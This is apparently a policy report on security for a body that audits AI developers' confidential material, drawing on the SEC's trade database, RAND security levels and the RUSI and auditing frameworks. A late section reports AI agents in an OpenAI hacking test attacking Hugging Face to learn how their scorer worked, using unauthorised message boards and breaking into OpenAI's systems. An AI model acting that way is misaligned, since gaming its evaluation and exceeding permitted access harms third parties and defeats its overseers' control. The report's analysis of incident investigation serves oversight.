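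Removing companies' tax numbers also prevented a possible filing error. These numbers have nine digits, like social security numbers, so a broker could have typed a person's number into the company field by mistake. Removing the field prevents this more reliably than telling thousands of people to fill it in correctly. METR had a similar problem when sensitive model outputs ended up in a database that was not supposed to contain them.

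The code that replaced social security numbers lets regulators recognise the same investor at different brokers. CAT creates it in three stages:

1. The broker runs the investor's number through a fixed calculation and sends CAT only the result.
2. An isolated part of CAT converts this result into a second code, which the broker never sees.
3. CAT attaches the second code to all the investor's orders, whichever broker they go through.

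The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out a weakness in the first stage. There are only a billion possible social security numbers, so an attacker could run the calculation on every one and list each number with its result. A computer that tried ten million numbers a second would finish in 100 seconds. An attacker who stole the results stored in CAT could then use the list to look up each investor's real number.

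The exchanges replied that CAT has to keep these results to recognize investors who already have a code. Otherwise, the same person would get a new one each time. They also said that CAT stores the results in a separate database, and that only a few approved staff can get access to it, and only temporarily. The SEC accepted this. A secret key in the calculation would make the list much harder to produce. But every broker would need the same key for the codes to match, and a secret shared that widely would be difficult to keep.

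The disagreement continued over whether the code itself is personal information. A group of exchanges led by the New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that the codes posed no privacy or security risk. SIFMA objected that a regulator who knows whose code it is can follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the investigation. The exchanges' claim seems too strong, because by their own account, regulators who know someone's social security number can enter it in CAT's search tool to find the code. A dishonest employee could therefore look up a neighbour, although the system's access records might expose the search.

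### The limits on bulk downloads

In 2020 the SEC also proposed rules on how regulators could use CAT's data. The rules would have required regulators' staff to do most of their analysis in controlled workspaces, where CAT's operator could enforce common security standards. They would have limited how much data a user could download outside those workspaces.

These limits address a risk that remains after the names are removed. If 29 exchanges and associations can each copy large amounts of the data, a thief can avoid CAT's own defences by stealing from whichever organisation protects its copy worst. Controlled workspaces would have reduced the number of copies, but the exchanges would presumably have had to adapt their surveillance software to run in them.

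The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In July 2026 the ASA was still complaining about downloads from CAT. Removing personal information was probably easier to agree on, because it cut costs and addressed the most common complaint. Controlled workspaces would have changed how every regulator worked and added to the cost of a system the industry already considered too expensive.

The order of these reforms matters for an intermediary because it would be easier to require a controlled workspace at the start than after each team of examiners has built its own tools. Developers are likely to negotiate hardest about what they hand over, and may pay less attention to where examiners keep their working copies.

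### What regulators gave up

A regulator who suspects an investor of illegal trading can still find all of that investor's orders under one code. To learn the investor's name, the regulator asks a broker that reported one of the orders. This adds a delay and reveals to the broker that the regulator is interested in its customer. If the broker is also under suspicion, the request could act as a warning.

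The loss is larger for companies. Regulators can find a company's name from its legal entity identifier, an international code, but fewer than 1% of the 4.2 million US companies and other entities in CAT had one in 2025. For the rest, regulators normally need to ask a broker or already know the company's tax number.

Regulators have long requested customer records from brokers through a system called electronic blue sheets. The replies contain social security numbers in plain text, according to the Financial Information Forum. If removing names from CAT leads regulators to make more of these requests, some of the risk would move to an older and possibly less secure system. In January 2026 the SEC urged the exchanges to build a better way to ask brokers for names, but did not order them to.

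Some invented figures show why this may still be a good tradeoff. Suppose a database covers 50 million investors, and regulators need to identify 5,000 of them each year. If the database contains every investor's name, one breach exposes all 50 million. If regulators instead request names only when they need them, a thief who steals a whole year's answers gets 5,000 names, or 0.01% of the total. The chance of a breach is the same in both cases. If each answer takes two days, the drawback is a two-day wait in 5,000 cases.

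An AI intermediary could not expect to reduce the data it collects by as much, because regulators investigate very few investors, whereas the intermediary would check every developer it served. It would need at least some sensitive evidence from all of them, but it could ask each one for less, such as the results of a single safeguard test instead of the full records of a model's development.

Replacing developers' names with codes would not help much either. A code hides one investor among millions, but a thief who stole files on five AI developers could probably identify each developer from the contents. Trading firms have a similar problem with CAT, because their orders may reveal valuable strategies even without customers' names. The SEC's redesign therefore protected ordinary investors better than professional trading firms, whose position is most like an AI developer's.

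In March 2026 the SEC approved a package of changes to CAT that included deleting data more than three years old, as the headline of Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) indicates. The SEC's stated aim was to cut costs, but deletion also leaves less for a thief to take. It may also remove evidence of frauds that take longer than three years to come to light.

### Leaks and the missing evidence of a breach

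A 2025 audit by the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found an "elevated" risk of leaks from CAT. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the agency took no steps to detect or prevent leaks by its own staff. For example, it could not monitor or block emails containing CAT data. The SEC told the inspector general that it had since introduced controls stricter than federal rules require, and it agreed to make all the recommended fixes.

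The email problem is worrying because the breach at the Comptroller of the Currency, which overlapped with this audit's period, showed how much information an attacker can get from a regulator's email. Removing names from CAT would make a stolen email less harmful to investors, but a table of one firm's orders could still help a competitor.

In July 2026 the ASA cited another report from the inspector general. An SEC employee, who has since retired, had opened an investigation file from home without permission and let her adult son look at it while she was out of the room. He posted a screenshot on the social network X in May 2025. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

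The file came from the system that the SEC's enforcement lawyers use to manage their cases, which is separate from CAT, though the ASA presented the incident as proof that CAT was unsafe. The incident shows that a regulator cannot rely on background checks and passwords to control what an employee does at home, but it is weak evidence of how well CAT would resist a hacker.

The ASA's choice of example is also some evidence that nobody has publicly exposed a breach of CAT. An organisation that had campaigned against the database for years would surely have mentioned a breach if it knew of one. This is weaker evidence against small leaks by insiders, since for at least twenty months the SEC could not have detected CAT data being sent out by email. A state intelligence service that secretly copied trading records would also have had no reason to disclose it.

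### The court ruling and the plan for the SEC to take over

CAT's annual cost had grown to about $250 million by 2025. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the bill to brokers. The ASA and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the plan on 25 July 2025. The ruling left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

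According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified passing the costs on. Security therefore did not decide the case, though it had dominated much of the public argument. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, which divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or association involved and the brokers on either side. The ASA and Citadel Securities challenged that too, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them.

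On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to own and operate CAT itself, with funding from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as before, but directly to the SEC or to an organisation it appointed. The 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for CAT would lose control of it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment on the proposal.

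Groups that disagree about much else support the plan. The ASA welcomed it, and SIFMA had called for something similar in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had already backed public funding. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes over, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Otherwise the SEC, which depends on Congress for its budget, could become responsible for the database without enough money to protect it.

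The change might not make CAT more secure. A single owner could more easily set one standard for everybody and could not blame anyone else for a breach. But that owner would be the SEC, which lost the EDGAR filings and could not monitor its staff's emails. If FINRA's subsidiary continued to operate the system, as SIFMA has suggested it could, many of the same people would be looking after the same data. Nasdaq and Cboe also want the exchanges to have equal access, so the number of users might hardly fall.

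The founders of an AI standards authority modelled on FINRA should probably note the proposed change in CAT's ownership. The exchanges built CAT on government orders, and they could now lose control of it to the government. Similarly, AI developers might agree to share test results with a body they run themselves, and a later administration could take over the body and its files. Their agreement could require the body to delete old material on a fixed schedule and destroy the rest before any transfer, but a new law could override these requirements.

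## Security requirements for a body that holds the material

An intermediary that keeps copies of developers' files, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) keeps brokers' trading records, has to decide which attackers to defend against. Stopping a hobbyist costs little, but nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a state intelligence service that has made the theft one of its top priorities.

Security specialists often discuss this choice using the Security Levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and five co-authors based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

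### Five classes of attacker

Nevo's team grouped attacks by the resources behind them. They called the groups operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a Security Level (SL) that should be enough to stop those attacks.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
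| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual criminal hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gang; also any insider | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State service on a routine operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

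The thief who used METR's key in March 2026 was probably OC1 or OC2. Brian Sweet and Jeffrey Wada, who leaked the lists of KPMG audits, count as OC3 because they were insiders, though they needed no budget. The Russian team in The Hague appears to fit OC4.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A body holding secrets from five frontier developers would be an obvious target for one of these operations, so an intermediary that keeps copies needs roughly SL4 security to have a good chance of withstanding a state intelligence service. It is harder to say whether the intermediary would attract an OC5 operation, since even the strongest states run only a handful of those.

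### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 demand

RAND lists example measures for each level. They accumulate, so an organisation at SL4 also does everything in the SL3 column.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central, dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network |
| Access | Software that makes copying difficult; several people approve sensitive actions | Specialised hardware for every outside connection | Supervision for everyone |
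| Staff | A programme to detect insiders | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors too | Personal protection for key people |
| Attack tests | A well-funded outside team | Testers who know how intelligence agencies work; attempts to steal the weights | A continuing search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The requirement in the last row accounts for much of the cost. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer. The chance of getting through two layers is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. At both Deloitte and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a single administrator account gave access to many people's email, so extra layers that trusted the same account would have added little protection.

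In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that it would require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The requirements for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses. The levels are also not a formal standard, so an intermediary cannot show its clients an SL4 certificate.

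### Progress since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, advised on its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

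Under the draft, a developer keeps its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on bandwidth should prevent a thief from getting the weights out even if other defences fail. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter protected areas without an escort, and then only in pairs.

The standard is for developers, but it would also affect intermediaries because it protects models' outputs and AI research as well as weights. A developer that followed it strictly presumably could not send transcripts from its most sensitive models to an auditor with ordinary office security.

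No developer appears to have publicly claimed a particular security level in 2026. Lisa Thiergart said in an undated talk, *Security*, that this information is not public, so outsiders have to estimate it. The head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, put most companies between SL2 and SL3 in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after April 2026, put them at roughly SL3.

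Even SL3 may be too high a rating, because it requires suppliers' security to match the developer's own, and outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor. But they used the model rather than stealing its weights, and the scale is about protecting weights.

If these estimates are right, a small auditor held to SL4 would need better security than its far richer clients have achieved. There is still a good reason to ask for it, because five developers' files are a more valuable target than one developer's.

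### Attackers with AI agents

RAND's attacker classes specify how many people an attacker has, but AI agents now do some of the work. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that criminals are using software designed for security testers, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, in an attack on the European Commission.

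The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. But the resellers matter to evaluators because they create a market for keys like the one METR lost.

The threat moved quickly within that month. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at anything like the rate at which AI was finding them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By 1 December, the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC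 advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to fix flaws within hours, whereas METR's written procedures in 2025 allowed three days for critical flaws.

AI probably now lets an attacker with an OC2 budget do some of what took an OC3 team in 2024, at least when searching for weak points. An intermediary should therefore treat the budgets in the table as out of date and expect more attackers at every level. Defenders benefit too, since software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. AI has probably had less effect on the methods that distinguish a state service, because recruiting an examiner or setting up an antenna outside an office still takes people.

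### When the secret fits on a page

The Security Levels suit weights, which are very large and which few people need to read directly. If a network lets out at most one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove a one-terabyte file of weights, and somebody should notice in that time. At the same rate, a gigabyte of test transcripts would take about 17 minutes, and a ten-kilobyte description of a training method would take a hundredth of a second. An examiner could also memorise the description.

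A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adapted the scale to methods and design knowledge. These can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer a year behind a rival could do nearly three times as much with the same chips by stealing the rival's methods.

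The study identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Six were new to the scale, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation and approaching former employees. Workshop participants ranked human spying as the greatest concern. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five Insight Security Levels (ISLs), which get steadily stricter about this:

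- At ISL2, only teams that need sensitive research receive it.
- At ISL3, each body of knowledge has a formal access list and a codeword. Staff may not use their own devices or removable drives for the work.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the groups. The organisation restricts foreign travel, allows remote work only from approved places and requires staff to report certain relationships.
- At ISL5, nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive groups and nobody works remotely. The organisation may even provide living quarters on site.

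An intermediary can divide its knowledge more easily than a developer can, because it can assign a separate team to each client, while a developer's researchers often need to combine ideas. But somebody has to make sure that the teams apply the same standard to Google as to OpenAI, and a chief examiner who read every file to do this would be the person spies would most want to recruit. The intermediary could instead give the chief examiner each team's scores and a short explanation, but not the underlying documents.

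AI assistants are another weak point. ISL4 rules out coding assistants that run on another company's servers. This is especially awkward for an intermediary because the developers it checks make the best assistants. An examiner who pasted Google's unpublished test results into Claude would be sending them to Anthropic.

### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has identified seven categories of risk in giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Its study, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

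| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden fault |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks through a mistake |
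| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login or key |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended, and someone exploits it |

The matrix covers eight kinds of access, from sending a model questions to changing its weights, and rates each against these categories, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it helps considerably, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly.

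The row for evaluation data and results best fits the files an intermediary would keep.

| Risk | Rating | How the results contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Not applicable | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | They show what the model can do and where development is heading |
| Model manipulation | Low | The same reason |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Medium | They show known weaknesses and defences |
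| Weaponisation | Low | Studies of possible threats could help attackers choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and test methods could leak |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief could take logins for the evaluation systems |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | – |

The only high rating fits what happened to METR in May 2026, when a bug in a public website exposed unpublished outputs. But some of the other ratings look too low for an intermediary with several clients. A thief with five developers' results could see which approaches work best and which safeguards fail at all of them, so capability reconstruction and safety bypass both deserve more concern. Access persistence also seems to apply, because the intermediary still has the files after the audit ends, even if the developer cancels the examiner's login.

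Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. The matrix does not account for correlated losses, because it assesses one evaluator's access to one developer at a time.

They also divide the work of protection between the developer and the evaluator. For each of seven risks, they list technical, procedural and contractual measures, 21 sets in all. They assign eight sets to the developer alone and the other thirteen to both jointly. The developer is responsible for every set of technical measures.

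That division makes sense for an evaluator who logs into the developer's systems, but it works badly for an intermediary that stores copies on its own machines. The RUSI scheme makes the developer responsible for strong logins, for example, but no developer could have secured the rented machine from which a thief took METR's key. An intermediary would need to accept sole responsibility for its own computers and let developers check them.

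Google paid for the study, although the authors say the views are not necessarily Google's. A developer has an interest in rules that let it keep control of evaluators' access. But the recommendations do not look like a pretext for refusing access, since the authors argue against blanket restrictions and want evaluators to have enough access to do useful work.

The study excludes government regulators, which is a more serious limit for this report. Two of the worst breaches described earlier were at regulators, the OCC and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Governments also face few of the contractual penalties that RUSI recommends.

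### Secure access from the auditors' side

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends for the leading developers soon, requires the auditor to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The paper considers the top two infeasible for now. Auditors working at higher levels would generally hold more information worth stealing.

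To protect this information, they suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work at the developer's offices. They also borrow two ideas from mergers. A "clean room" is a closed space, physical or digital, for studying confidential files. A "clean team" is a group that may read those files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors could also examine different parts of a company, so that none learns everything.

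To support these arrangements, auditors would be legally liable for breaches, face professional penalties for mishandling information, and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from a developer. Developers should not be able to watch the tests, since they could then prepare their models for them. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, which would discourage developers from using security as an excuse to hide problems.

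Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate developers' models and so gain from wider access. RUSI's funder has the opposite interest. Both works recommend contracts with clear limits on access and ways to end it, and their agreement despite these opposing interests makes the recommendation more persuasive.

### Nine requirements

No published standard covers an intermediary that stores several developers' secrets. The following list combines the measures above with the failures in earlier cases.

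| Requirement | In practice | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated systems | Developers' files stay on a network with no link to the internet or ordinary email | The OCC's stolen emails; METR's faulty query tool |
| Separate stores and staff for each developer | Different keys, machines and examiners; no administrator who can open everything | METR's misfiled outputs; Wada's access to KPMG's list |
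| Short retention | Automatic deletion soon after each audit | The nuclear inspectorate's forgotten server |
| Limits on bulk export | Small quotas, a second person's approval and alarms | Sweet's copy of his computer's files; the downloads from Mercor |
| Vetting and rules on later employment | Repeated background checks; a waiting period before joining a client | The inspectors who moved to KPMG |
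| Counter-intelligence support | Warnings and training from a security service; searches for listening devices | The Russian team in The Hague |
| Independent attack tests | Outsiders try to steal planted files, by deceiving staff as well as by hacking | Flaws at METR and the OCC that outside researchers found first |
| Breach notice to all clients | A warning within 72 hours of discovery to every developer whose files were within reach | Deloitte's count of only six "impacted" clients; the OCC's late warnings |
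| Protection against compelled disclosure | Files the intermediary cannot open alone; a legal shield | American use of the UN inspections in Iraq |

The isolated network needs its own messaging system, or examiners will discuss their work by ordinary email. The chemical weapons inspectorate already uses a separate network, so a fairly small organisation can run one.

Deleting files early can reduce the risk more per dollar than any other requirement. An intermediary that completes ten audits a year and deletes each set of files after 90 days holds about two and a half audits' worth at any time. It would eventually hold 70 if it kept the files for seven years, as American audit firms normally do with their working papers. However, a developer may dispute a finding after the intermediary has deleted the evidence. The contract could set a deadline for disputes and require the developer to preserve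 its originals until then.

Export limits should be in place before examiners start work, unlike those that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed for CAT.

Rules on examiners' later employment are hard to write. California, where METR and several leading developers are based, makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable. The developers could promise not to hire recent examiners, but US authorities have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire one another's staff, so they would need legal advice first.

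In financial auditing, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This rule would be a mistake if there were only one intermediary, because a developer could escape its audits by hiring an examiner. Paying departing examiners to wait six months before starting a new job seems safer. Most test results would be out of date by then, although many training methods would still be current.

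### Demands from courts and governments

An intermediary may be legally required to hand over its files, even if it keeps out every hacker. In the United States, a person suing an AI developer can ask a court to make third parties produce relevant documents. Almost anyone with a claim against the developer would want an auditor's record of failed safety tests. Government agencies have further powers to demand information, and some national security demands forbid the recipient to tell anyone about them. A confidentiality clause in a contract does not override these court orders or government demands.

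Deleting files on schedule helps, but only if the intermediary does so routinely. Once it expects a lawsuit, it may have a duty to preserve evidence.

The intermediary could also encrypt each developer's files so that opening them requires two keys, and give one key to the developer. A government that wanted the files would then have to approach the developer, which would learn of the demand and could challenge it. A developer could also lock examiners out in the middle of an audit by withholding its key, so the contract would have to treat that as a failure to comply.

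A law could offer stronger protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shields the inspection files of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from civil lawsuits. But the act lets the board share them with the SEC and law enforcement, so a similar law for AI would protect developers from litigants much better than from the government.

Moving the intermediary abroad would only change which government could make demands. RAND warns that its security levels mostly assume a foreign attacker. Weights are much harder to protect where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home.

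### Help from a host government

A small intermediary probably needs a state service's help to defend itself against other state services. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies seek support from their own country's intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. Nevo has since gone further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

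A security service that helps protect an intermediary may also want the files it holds. The service can warn the intermediary about a hostile group, train its staff or search its offices for listening devices without reading a developer's documents. If it monitors the intermediary's network, however, it may see everything on that network. An intermediary with foreign clients should accept warnings, training and searches but refuse network monitoring, even though this leaves it less able to detect an intruder.

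Government vetting would also shrink the supply of examiners. US security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many AI researchers working in America are not citizens. An intermediary could reserve the most sensitive work for cleared staff, but then a few people would see the most valuable secrets of several clients.

### Cost and staffing

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SL4 would cost a small auditor. The speaker from Palisade Research guessed in 2024 that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this was not a careful estimate. Applying that share to an auditor would also be misleading, because much of the cost does not depend on size. For example, a nonprofit with 30 employees needs a shielded room as much as a company with 5,000 does.

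Keeping one security specialist on duty at all hours means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people once holidays and illness are included. That would be a sixth of the staff at an organisation of 30, about METR's size in 2025. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, not including equipment or attack tests. An outside firm could monitor the organisation's systems for less money, but that firm would become another target.

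Having a separate team for each client raises costs. If 20 of the 30 employees are researchers and there are four clients, each client gets a team of five. Those five have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and whatever else the developer has promised to guard against. One biologist could serve all four clients if the teams weren't separate, but separate teams mean the organisation needs four biologists or has to leave some teams without one.

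The developers could easily afford all this. If full protection cost $10 million a year, six companies would pay less than $1.7 million each, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But an auditor that depends on its clients' money may be reluctant to criticise them. A fixed charge on every developer, collected by somebody else and unaffected by the findings, would reduce that problem. METR avoids it by relying on donations, but a new audit firm may not find donors as generous.

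### Whether secure audits would be too slow

Secure premises and vetted staff can take years to prepare, but the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Those auditors will therefore have to start with the security they already have. It would be sensible to limit what they may copy at first and allow more as their defences improve.

Other delays recur in every audit. If two people must approve each transfer out of the isolated network and each approval takes half a day, an audit that needs ten transfers would take five more working days. An auditor could fit this delay into the 30 days in which US agencies can examine a model before release, but not into the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually gets for its tests.

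Brundage and colleagues also want continuous automated checks on the fastest-changing parts of a company's systems. A network without outside connections cannot support these checks. But the fastest-changing part is often the released product, which any customer can use, so an auditor can monitor it from an ordinary computer. Records of training methods and internal incidents change more slowly and are far more sensitive. Examiners can study them in a secure room a few times a year without delaying a launch.

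Unreleased models are the hardest case because they are secret and must be tested quickly. An intermediary that applied every ISL4 rule to a three-day test would probably finish after the launch, and developers under pressure would soon ask for exceptions. The intermediary could prepare the approved machines, staff and test questions beforehand, leaving only the test for those three days. If the developer still did not allow enough time, the intermediary should report that it could not reach a conclusion rather than copy the results to a faster, less secure system.

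## Arrangements that leave the material with the developers

An intermediary can check a developer's files without keeping copies of them. Its examiners can read them at the developer's offices, or the intermediary can use software that gives it only an agreed result. A thief who broke into the intermediary would then find much less. But the developer keeps control of the evidence, which makes it harder to catch the developer breaking a promise.

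### Six days at OpenAI

In an on-site examination, the developer and the examiners first agree on the questions, the records the examiners may see and what the examiners may publish. The examiners then read the records on the developer's premises and systems, interview staff and ask for anything that seems to be missing. They take away only their findings, and the developer usually checks the draft for secrets.

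METR did something close to this in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test in July, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in detail.

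OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from those days. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not cover either. They had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

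The day before it reached this agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises that view, which differs widely from the agreement.

| | What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models; the missing one ran about 95% of the agents |
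| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, with the agents' reasoning |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

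The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they depended on OpenAI to find the relevant records. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. The result suggested that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any on-site examiner could use a similar check to test whether the developer has left something out.

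The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators analysed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit, although the same model had run some of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and was often biased towards the agent whose transcript it was reading. A competitor's model might have been less biased, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to that competitor.

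OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI let them publish only thirty and had them paraphrase others. They stated at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the investigators objected.

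### Is this still independent?

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes a security blog, calls embedding researchers inside a developer "the conflict, stated as the method" (*METR DFIR Role*, 2026). OpenAI set the dates, assembled the data, provided the credit and the desks, and could edit the result. He compares this with an air crash investigation in which the airline chooses the flight recorder and edits the tone of the report. Airlines and manufacturers do take part in American crash investigations, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the investigators have legal powers and read the recorder in their own laboratory.

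A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that the report should not be called independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another, responding to similar criticism, said that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their initial access proved too limited.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the problem of goodwill. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, and other evaluators probably face the same pressure when writing their reports.

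Most of these faults came from the contract rather than from where the investigators worked. A different contract, or a law, could let examiners choose the dates and run their own searches on the developer's machines. It could let the developer remove trade secrets but not findings, and have a neutral lawyer settle disputes about which is which. When banks stopped sending files to the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank examiners who kept working on site had that kind of authority.

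One of Ottenheimer's complaints does follow from leaving the records with OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can search them, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. An intermediary with its own copies could ask a second team to check the first team's work. With on-site examination, the second team can do this only if the developer has kept exactly the same records and grants access again.

### Employee-level access

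In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). This access deals with the worst weakness of the OpenAI exercise, because an examiner who can search internal documents like any employee does not have to guess what to ask for, and the developer cannot so easily choose the evidence.

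Giving outside examiners employee-level access also moves the security risk to the developer. A thief who took over such an examiner's account at Anthropic could reach whatever an employee can, without breaking into METR's files. Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets with an ordinary employee's access. A developer can reduce the danger by lending examiners its own laptops, blocking downloads and closing the accounts after each review. The laptops would prevent the mistake that exposed METR's key, which was stolen from a machine METR did not manage.

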